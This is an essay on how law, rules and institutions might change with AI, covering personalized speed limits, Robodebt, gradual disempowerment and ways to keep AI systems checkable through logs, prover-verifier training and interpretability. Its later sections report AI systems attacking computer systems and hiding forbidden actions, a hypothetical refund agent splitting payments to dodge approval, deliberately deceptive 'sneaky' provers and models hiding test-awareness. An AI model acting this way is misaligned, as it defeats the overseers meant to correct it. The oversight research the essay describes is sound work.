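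Law therefore looks like another layer that exists because people can't handle the detail. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement, argues that governing by rules helps people work around their limits. They retain and process little information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits have less reason to value governing by rules. But only the first of these limits concerns memory and calculation, and an official with a perfect memory could still show favouritism.

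### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Lawmakers can set a numerical speed limit, or they can enact a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and let a judge decide what it means in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess how a judge will interpret them and the judge has to decide what they require.

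The better choice depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose the survey needed to set a speed limit costs €5,000, and that without a limit each disputed fine requires €500 of expert evidence. The limit saves money after ten disputes, so a busy road should have one, but a quarry track with three regular drivers probably shouldn't. Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, since a rule written in advance can be as intricate as a tax code. Speed limits are crude because detail takes a lot of work to write down and learn in advance, and AI could make both much easier.

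In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a standard requiring drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. Police fined a man for driving at 85 miles an hour, but the officer gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful there. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down because it didn't give drivers enough notice of what they had to do. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* suggests that an app could now give that notice by predicting what a court would find reasonable, given past rulings, the road and the weather. If so, standards become more attractive, since uncertainty was their main drawback.

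In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett go further and expect prediction to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact only a general objective. An algorithm would turn it into a microdirective, an instruction for one person in one situation, and communicate it when that person needs it. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, they see early signs of this at road junctions. A yield sign is like a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a traffic light that responds to traffic is a step towards a microdirective.

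### Two drivers on one road

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat argue for a similar change in their book *Personalized Law*. In their example, reported in UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?*, a novice driving in a strange city in the rain would have a lower speed limit than an experienced driver on a familiar route in the sun. Ben-Shahar gives a hypothetical in which such limits prevent 30% of 40,000 annual road deaths, saving 12,000 lives.

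A small model with invented figures shows where a gain could come from, and what might cancel it. Anna has driven for twenty years and Ben passed his test last month. They are on the same road on the same afternoon, and an hour is worth €20 to each of them. Suppose the expected cost of accidents rises with the square of speed, and that Ben's is always about 3.4 times Anna's. At a speed of *v* km/h, each kilometre then costs a driver

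20/v + a·v²

where *a* measures how risky the driver is. The first term is the cost of time and the second is the cost of accidents. Their sum is lowest when *v* is the cube root of 10/*a*. With *a* at 0.0000137 for Anna and 0.0000463 for Ben, the best speeds are 90 km/h for Anna and 60 km/h for Ben. The best single limit for both is about 70 km/h.

| Arrangement | Anna's cost per 100 km | Ben's cost per 100 km | Together |
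|---|---|---|---|
| Both drive at 70 | €35.29 | €51.26 | €86.55 |
| Anna drives at 90, Ben at 60 | €33.33 | €50.00 | €83.33 |
| Anna is stuck behind Ben at 60 | €38.27 | €50.00 | €88.27 |

On an empty road, personal limits save nearly 4%. But if Anna catches up with Ben and can't overtake, the two of them do worse than under the ordinary sign. A better system would detect this and set their limits together, at about 70 each for two cars in one lane. So part of the sign's value comes from everyone having the same limit. Pedestrians also rely on that when they judge whether they have time to cross.

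Valuing an hour at €20 is a political decision. If lawmakers valued it at €10 instead, Anna's limit would fall to about 71 km/h and Ben's to about 48. Casey and Niblett stress that an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would set every limit at zero, so somebody has to state exactly how much weight to give to time, injuries, fuel and pollution. Lawmakers who put up an ordinary speed limit sign never have to state those weights. Casey and Niblett think disagreement about objectives will probably be the biggest obstacle to their proposal, and that conventional law may survive where that disagreement is deep. In criminal sentencing, for example, retribution and deterrence lead to different sentences.

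They have good evidence for areas where the objective is clear. They cite Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions, in which judges have to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. An algorithm's predictions could have reduced crime and the number of people in detention. The predictions could also have reduced racial disparities, although the designers hadn't made that an objective.

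Lawmakers who can't agree on an objective could have an algorithm predict what judges would decide and turn those predictions into instructions. That would get rid of eccentric rulings, but Casey and Niblett admit that it would preserve any bias most judges share, and that the law would stop developing because there would be few new cases to learn from.

### What general rules do besides simplifying

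In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of Rex, a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the eight, which are a useful test for a personal speed limit shown on a dashboard.

| Lawmaking fails when | A personal limit on the dashboard |
|---|---|
| Officials decide every case separately, without rules | The only general rule left is to obey the display |
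| People can't find out the rules | Drivers see their own limit, but perhaps not how the system sets it |
| Rules apply to past conduct | No problem, if the limit appears in time |
| People can't understand the rules | The number is clear, but the reasons for it may not be |
| Rules contradict each other | The display shows one limit at a time |
| Rules demand the impossible | The system can allow for the car, the load and the weather |
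| Rules change too often for people to plan by them | The limit may change every minute |
| Officials don't apply the rules they announced | Software can enforce exactly what it displayed, though outsiders need records to confirm it |

The personal limit does at least as well as a sign on several of these criteria, but it does badly on generality and stability. Casey and Niblett respond to the concern about complexity with the example of a smart traffic light. Its full instructions would be incomprehensible to a driver, since they depend on traffic patterns, weather, the time of day and the position of other cars, but the driver only has to see red or green.

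That is enough for somebody who only wants to obey the law. People also use the law to plan, so they need to know what rules will apply later. If the kettle shop promises delivery by noon tomorrow, it has to know tonight roughly how fast its driver will be allowed to go. Before it starts selling in another country, it has to know what refunds it will owe there next year. An app could forecast these rules, but the government wouldn't have to follow the forecast.

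Casey and Niblett answer part of this by suggesting that a government could commit in advance to an objective and to an algorithm that no official can alter after people have acted. This would protect people from officials who reinterpret a vague standard to punish somebody they dislike. For tax, however, Casey and Niblett also consider hiding the instruction until the taxpayer has acted, so that nobody can search it for loopholes. They accept that taxpayers would remain uncertain, which would deliberately recreate much of the problem that Montana's drivers had.

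#### Equal treatment

Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, argues that treating people identically while ignoring relevant differences is unjust. He is answering the objection that personal limits break the principle that the law is the same for everyone. He would give people who are poorer, less educated or more prone to mistakes more time to withdraw from a contract. But he thinks personalization suits constitutional rights badly, because their value to society far exceeds their value to each holder. He also thinks it is hard to apply where the information is sensitive and difficult to verify, as with family life or mental health, and that it mustn't classify people as dangerous because of the effects of past discrimination.

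Much of the benefit is available without giving each person a separate law. Endicott's *Law is Impersonal* takes an example from Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, in which one driver gets a $39 parking ticket and a richer one pays $97. A law that sets a basic fine and multiplies it by 2.5 for people in a higher income band is still a general rule that anyone can look up. An income tax with allowances is also a general rule, and a much better one than a tax that charges everyone the same amount. Endicott contrasts this with a tax based on an algorithm's estimate of what each person can afford, where the state could give no reason for the amount except that the algorithm had produced it.

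Endicott's alternative follows from Kaplow's distinction between timing and complexity. If AI makes detailed rules easier to write and look up, lawmakers can have more detailed rules without giving up general ones. A road could have published speed limits for wet weather, darkness and new drivers. That would achieve part of the gain shown in the table, and drivers could still check the limit before setting out.

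A shared rule also makes unfairness easier to see. Suppose the law gives one customer 14 days to return a kettle and another customer 60 days to return the same model. If the shop refuses a return, the customer can't tell from a friend's experience whether the shop has broken the law, and a consumer group can't print one deadline for everyone on a leaflet. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and help people detect injustice, whereas personalization weakens social enforcement and legal activism. An app that told customers their own deadlines would help them tell whether the shop had broken the law, provided the app was right.

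#### Room to contest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes procedures that people commonly expect before the state penalises them, including a hearing before an independent tribunal, a chance to question the evidence, and reasons that respond to their arguments. If Ben is fined for driving at 68 with a limit of 60, he can dispute his recorded speed as he could today, but to dispute the limit he has to find out what the system believed about him and why that mattered.

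Casey and Niblett think that critics who demand to see an algorithm's reasoning are asking for something that judges don't provide either, since a written opinion may only justify a decision the judge made for other reasons. They propose disclosing the algorithm's objective, how the programmers pursued it, how they chose the data, and the results of audits. These disclosures would help people judge whether the system works overall, but they wouldn't much help a person whom the system had confused with someone of the same name.

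In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) imagine a "legal satnav" that notifies people of their duties as they go, and argue that its widespread use would replace law with management. In their view, the state must treat people as able to decide and act for themselves, and must act for reasons it can give and answer for. They concede that every general rule is partly arbitrary because its line could have been drawn elsewhere. A voting age of 18, for example, excludes some mature 17-year-olds. But a community can debate and change that age, and Endicott thinks an algorithm that scored each teenager's maturity would be worse, even if more accurate.

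This objection is weakest for traffic, since few people mind being managed by traffic lights. Fuller himself thought that some tasks of government need managerial direction rather than general rules. So microdirectives could be a sensible replacement for some traffic rules but a terrible one for rules about voting or prison.

### When the state does the simplifying

Governments also simplify for their own convenience, and the political scientist James C. Scott describes the results in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, German foresters who wanted predictable timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce. The first generation of trees did very well, but the next grew noticeably worse because the foresters had cleared away much of the plant, insect and soil life that the trees needed.

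France's tax on doors and windows had a similar fault. Officials could roughly judge a house's size by counting its openings from the street. To lower their tax, people built houses with fewer openings, and according to Scott their health suffered for more than a century.

These cases support the argument for removing crude rules. A tax office that knew each household's circumstances wouldn't need to count windows, and a forester with an AI that tracked every species might have left the undergrowth alone. But detailed knowledge increases what officials can do, whatever their aims. Scott gives the example of Amsterdam in 1941, under German occupation, when the city office of statistics used its very thorough population records to map where Jews lived. The occupiers used such information to deport them. Scott observes that a government could in principle have used the same knowledge to feed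 people.

Scott blames the worst state-run disasters on a combination of simplification, excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian government, and a society too weak to resist it. AI could reduce the first, but it would not by itself reduce the other three and could make some of them worse. Personal speed limits would require the government to know where each driver is and how well they drive. Ben-Shahar admits that so much data might be more chilling in the government's hands than in Google's or Amazon's, but he thinks the lives saved could justify it. A country confident in its courts might reasonably agree, but a later government would still have the data.

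### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a simplification as crude as the window tax. From 2015 to 2019, the country's welfare agency compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records mostly gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When it had no more detailed figures, the system, which did not use AI, divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

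In a hypothetical case, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims the benefit for the other half. They report everything correctly and owe nothing. But the system averages their A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights. At the resulting A$1,000 a fortnight, the benefit would be zero, so the system calculates that all 13 payments were mistaken and that the person owes A$6,500.

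Before the scheme, staff checked such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the agency sent letters and left recipients to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Official checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in the Federal Court in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

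The royal commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began. People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled several times that an average didn't prove a debt. The agency didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where the outcome would have been public, and it went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so hundreds of thousands of people in the same position couldn't learn of them.

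Better data would have prevented the arithmetical error. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and an AI with those records would not need to average. But the agency would still have been able to make people disprove its claims and to ignore the cases it lost. Anyone automating a public decision should find out who has the burden of proof and whether a successful challenge changes how later cases are decided.

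### Whether AI erodes institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the danger goes well beyond badly designed programs. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that, on their account, the harm mostly occurs when AI is working exactly as intended.

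Paul Horwitz explains their three charges in a review for Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend new work. The first is that AI erodes expertise. If junior lawyers hand their research and drafting to a machine, they may never acquire the judgement that senior lawyers learned by doing that work. The second is that AI short-circuits decisions by removing the points where somebody might reflect, object or change course. The third is that AI isolates people, so they lose the habit of dealing with colleagues and opponents and of accepting an institution's roles and rules.

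Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never quite say what they are comparing AI with. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to be comparing it with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they do. Perlman's best example, which Horwitz gives, is somebody who can't afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all.

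Robodebt gives some support to each side. The agency removed the employees who would have telephoned an employer, which is the sort of short circuit Hartzog and Silbey describe. But this happened without AI. People still made the important decisions at the agency, and they disregarded legal doubts and a tribunal. An AI that helped 433,000 people write proper objections might have ended the scheme sooner.

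Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because he values the article for treating institutions as social processes rather than machines for producing decisions. He thinks people's commitment to institutional roles was already collapsing and that AI may be speeding this up. The long decline in public trust fits this view better than the view that AI is the main cause. If he is right, the "death sentence" claim is hard to test, because an institution could fail after adopting AI for reasons that predate it.

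The charge about expertise is easier to test and seems the strongest. A court could compare clerks who learned to write opinions with AI and clerks who learned without it, and see which group catches more errors five years later. If the clerks who relied on AI did worse, the court would have reason to keep some work for people even where AI does it better, much as a hospital lets trainees do operations that a senior surgeon would do faster.

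### If institutions no longer need people

Both sides of that debate assume that people will continue to staff institutions and have some influence over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions this, arguing that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because of laws and votes, and partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.

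A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs clerks and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and it has to worry about strikes. If AI did nearly all the work, the government could rely on taxes from AI companies and run its offices and much of its army with machines. Citizens might still vote, but the government could ignore them at less risk. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Each replacement could be cheaper, popular and sensible by itself, and any company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors.

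The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence the state, and AI-made news and entertainment could make people less inclined to object. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, they might have little bargaining power left.

Colleen Taylor's part in Robodebt illustrates the kind of dependence that would disappear. Taylor, a compliance officer at the welfare agency, told senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was wrong. They didn't stop it, but she later gave evidence to the royal commission. An office run entirely by software would have had no such employee. Its designers could train an AI to raise objections, but the people it objected to might be able to turn the objections off.

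Oil-dependent countries are the nearest existing comparison. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes has less need to bargain with its citizens, and many such governments are repressive. Norway is a counterexample, because it had well-established democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work as teachers, nurses and police officers.

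Another objection is that democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This is true, and it shows that economic usefulness isn't the only reason societies look after people. But those groups have votes and relatives who work, so their treatment is limited evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's work.

A more hopeful reply is that AI would strengthen citizens too. Somebody with a capable and loyal AI could follow every bill in parliament, find allies and challenge every wrong decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds that AI can serve each user faithfully without solving a problem caused by competition between users. For example, each shop owner might be better off replacing their staff with AI, whatever happens to workers in general. This argument is fair for markets but weaker for politics,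 where the same tools would make it easier for people to agree on a law that binds them all.

The argument also holds only if AI replaces most human labour, including jobs that people might prefer to leave to other people or that the law could reserve for them. The timing is very uncertain. Even so, the argument identifies a cumulative risk that assessing one layer at a time will miss. Replacing the clerks in any single benefits office takes almost no power away from citizens, but replacing the clerks in every office could take away a great deal.

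### Who gets to decide

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

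*Newsweek* reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. All three companies sell AI and compete with one another, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what any of the companies would do.

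Amodei's distinction is useful, but the speed limit shows that the line can be hard to find. An AI that drives Anna's car at or below the posted limit is completing a task. An AI that calculates a safe speed for her also seems to be completing a task, until the police can fine her for exceeding it. Her dashboard would look the same whoever chose the values of an hour and a life used in that calculation. If parliament has openly debated both values and can change them, the AI is still carrying out parliament's decision. But if the supplier chose them and nobody in parliament knows what they are, the AI or its supplier is governing.

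In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They expect changes in people and organisations to determine how fast AI affects society, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore urge governments and others to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

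Public administration involves some questions with checkable answers, such as whether a benefit payment matches a payslip, and others without them, such as how much hardship a government should accept in order to catch fraud. An AI that is excellent at the first kind may be no guide to the second. That is a reason to automate much of the checking but leave the rules to people who can lose an election over them.

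But reform has to happen in time, and Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could speed everything up. Although Robodebt's calculation was one line of arithmetic and people objected to it from the start, Australia took four years to stop using it and nearly four more to establish publicly how it had happened.

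## Deciding what people must still be able to check

Someone who received a Robodebt letter could find the mistake with a pencil, because the whole calculation was a year's income divided by 26. An AI's mistakes can be far harder to trace. This gives people a reason to keep some layers that AI could do without:

1. AI systems make mistakes, and they sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them.
2. People have to be able to notice this and correct it.
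3. To notice it, they need something they can read.
4. Some layers, such as source code and written rules, give them that.
5. So people should keep those layers even where AI works just as well without them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) treats the first two steps as the reason to monitor AI. There is plenty of evidence for the first. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The second step also requires somebody with the power to act, which is where Robodebt went wrong.

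The fourth and fifth steps are much easier to dispute. People could read any of several things, and an AI might be able to write something readable whenever they need it.

### Four things a person could read

Suppose the kettle shop lets an agent handle refunds, and a manager has to approve any refund above €100. One evening the agent pays the same customer two refunds of €90, ten minutes apart. The manager could investigate in four places.

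| What the manager reads | What it can show | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The product, here the refund program's code | The program compares each payment with the limit separately | Why the agent made two payments |
| The specification | Nobody thought about split refunds when writing the rule | Whether the program follows the rule |
| The record of actions | Both payments were for the same order | Anything the system didn't log |
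| The agent's reasoning | Two kettles were faulty, or the agent wanted to avoid asking for approval | Anything the agent didn't write down |

The record is usually the best place to start, because it takes little effort to keep and the manager can read it without knowing how the program works. People need to check the specification themselves, because only they can decide whether a rule expresses what they want. Checking the code matters less where a test suite or a proof checker can determine whether the result is right. Checking the reasoning matters most when the same actions could come from a harmless aim or a bad one, and when the harm would be too great to wait and see what happens.

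The oversight argument supports readable specifications and records almost everywhere, but readable source code only where other checks on the program's behaviour are too weak.

Programmers who direct agents seem to be reaching a similar view. In *From Prompt to Process*, Macedo (2026) compared six popular frameworks for organising the work of coding agents. The frameworks were converging on specifications that outlast a single session, traceable changes and human review. Recurring risks included code drifting from its specification and people trusting generated documents too much. Macedo wrote one of the six frameworks and scored them all without a second rater, so the scores deserve some caution.

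### Producing a readable view on demand

The main reply to the oversight argument is that the product itself doesn't have to be readable. Di Santi argues that people can read a program in a different form from the one the machine keeps. An agent could store the refund program in whatever form runs best and translate it when someone has a question. The manager would get two sentences about the €100 limit, a tax inspector a table, and a programmer code in a familiar language.

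This reply is strong because a layer built into the product suits one kind of reader, and source code never suited managers or customers. Most people affected by a program have always relied on someone else to explain it, and AI makes such explanations much easier to get.

But the compiler makes the program from the source code, so a programmer who changes the source changes what the program does. An explanation has no such connection to the program, so it can be wrong without anything failing. Di Santi admits a similar problem with the generated program, which can violate its specification "in ways no human sees".

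For ordinary software, people can restore much of that connection with a round trip. An AI translates the binary into readable source, an ordinary compiler turns that source back into binary, and people run both programs on the same inputs. Any difference in behavior means the translation is wrong, while matching behavior shows only that it is accurate for those inputs. The names and comments could still mislead because their meaning doesn't affect the compiled program, so a function called `check_limit` might not check anything.

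Records are a clear exception to the reply. No AI can recover what the refund agent did last Tuesday if nothing recorded it. If the shop regenerates its program every week, it also has to keep last Tuesday's version, or the explanation will describe the wrong program. A shop that plans to rely on views made on demand has to set up its system to keep the material an AI will need to make them.

### Training for answers that people can check

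How developers train an AI affects how readable its answers are. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first rewarded a model only for getting the final answer right. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

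Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably at the start of the model's training. Later they became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking would have been most useful.

The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller, weaker model, the verifier, could check. They trained the verifier to judge those solutions, and trained the prover both to help and to deceive it. They wanted the system to have *completeness*, which means that a helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. They also wanted *soundness*, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it.

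| Prover's role | Convincing and correct | Convincing but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reward | Penalty |
| Sneaky | Penalty | Reward |

In either role, a solution that the verifier found less convincing than average got a flat penalty. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions that included the latest deceptions. The verifiers became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

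Making an agent's decisions more readable can be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent decides 1,000 refund requests. A version trained only for correctness gets 950 right, and staff catch half of its 50 mistakes, so 25 get through. A more readable version gets 900 right, but staff catch 80 of its 100 mistakes, so 20 get through. The readable version lets fewer mistakes through as long as staff catch more than three quarters of its mistakes, though the shop has to redo 80 decisions instead of 25.

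The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings. If they are right, a model very similar to an agent is a bad choice to check that agent's work.

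A more basic limit of the experiment is that the researchers already knew the right answers. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it eventually learned to write persuasive nonsense. Yet people most need readable answers when they have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable answers to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems. The contractors also had only 45 seconds to check each answer, so the experiment shows little about what a specialist could find in an afternoon.

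Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem by any method and another turn the solution into something people can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this with a fixed solver and a trained translator. The translations seemed easier to read, and the system lost no accuracy. This is encouraging for the idea of views on demand, though nobody has yet measured how much the translations help human readers.

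A checkable solution shows that an answer is right, however the solver reached it, but it is less helpful for finding out what an AI was trying to do. For example, a translator could write the manager a flawless case for paying the customer €180 without mentioning that the agent split the payment to avoid asking for approval.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, try to read such aims more directly. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy do this accurately.

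When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so.

This is the same kind of round trip as recompiling translated source code, but the check is weaker because the two copies train together, whereas an ordinary compiler is independent of the translator. In principle, the copies could come to use "the weather is mild" to mean "avoid detection", and the second copy would still rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that nothing in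 the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and used other methods to confirm their main findings.

The descriptions contain errors. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model was reading. A researcher can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't catch a false statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements.

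Anthropic also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motivation, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips, and show dozens of other odd behaviors. Automated auditors had to work out the motivation without seeing the training data. The new method raised their success rate from less than 3% to 12–15%, so they still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give roughly a three in four chance of at least one right answer, but somebody would still have to identify it.

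The method is also expensive, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Suppose an agent's session runs to 100,000 tokens and each one needs a 300-token description. At five dollars per million tokens, describing them all would cost $150, while a model could read the session itself for 50 cents. A company might pay that after a serious incident, but not to check every refund.

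A plausible description is weak evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several established interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. They recommend comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives, including the possibility that there is nothing to find. Their review predates Anthropic's method, but this precaution applies to any translator.

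By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved its main effort away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey writes that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such translations on its working systems, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a first line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

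Other researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. On this view, earlier networks looked tangled because of ordinary faults in their design and in researchers' tools. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, offer some support by showing that individual neurons help auditors uncover hidden behaviour, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. But understanding most of the neurons is still a long way from understanding what they do together.

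Models usually write out some of their reasoning before they act. Reading this text is the easiest way for people or other models to see how a model reasons, but it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

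The argument that AI can provide views on demand is therefore much stronger for programs than for the agents that write them. A software team can test a translated program by running it, but nobody has an equally good test for an account of an agent's motives. It would therefore be unwise to remove a record or an approval step just because a model can explain itself.

### Laws that require something to inspect

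Some laws already settle part of this question. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Suppose the kettle shop uses AI to rank applicants for a driver's job. The supplier must design the system to log events automatically, and the shop must keep those logs for at least six months. The shop must also assign someone to oversee the system, with the training and authority to overrule or stop it. If the decision seriously harms an applicant, they can ask what part the AI played and what the main reasons were. But the Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

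None of these duties requires readable source code or a full account of the model. A supplier that kept good logs could produce the explanation on demand, provided the explanation was accurate. These duties cover two of the four things in the refund example, the record of actions and some account of the reasons, and they add a person who can intervene. The Act also covers the specification by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that includes the design specifications and main design choices.

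The main duties in the EU AI Act have not started yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months without changing the requirements for human oversight. Raposo (2026), who had criticised the original duties as excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly delayed the duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

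| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI (AI Act) | 2 August 2026 |
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |
| Logs and human oversight for AI in hiring, credit and benefits (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| List a product's software components (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 |
| Logs and human oversight for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover (AI Act) | August 2028 |

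The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, applies to products that contain software, such as a kettle its owner can switch on from a phone. The manufacturer has to keep a machine-readable list of components that covers at least the libraries the product's software uses directly. When somebody finds a flaw in one of those libraries, the manufacturer can see at once from the list whether its kettles are affected.

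Copying functions out of libraries makes this list shorter but less useful. If an agent rewrites a function and reproduces the flaw, the library no longer appears on the list, even though the kettle is just as vulnerable. A manufacturer that lets agents do this should record where each rewritten function came from, whether or not the law requires it.

Aviation has demanding rules of this kind. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, so that a reviewer can see what each part is for. For the most critical software, they must do extra checks on any machine code the compiler adds that doesn't correspond to the source.

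Backward tracing would have helped Cloudflare when it rebuilt Next.js. The rule that kept one visitor's details out of another's page existed only in the old code. Under DO-178C, a reviewer would have asked which requirement that code served, and somebody would have had to write the rule down.

Such a standard would be very awkward to meet with binary written directly by an AI, because the developers would have to find another way to link each part of the machine code to a requirement. Aviation rules allow generated code to be used without a separate check if the developers show that the generator is dependable enough, but that would be far harder for an AI than for a generator that applies fixed rules. Full tracing makes sense for aircraft because a crash can't be undone, but it is too expensive for a kettle shop, which can usually correct a wrong charge the next day.

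### Answering for something without understanding it

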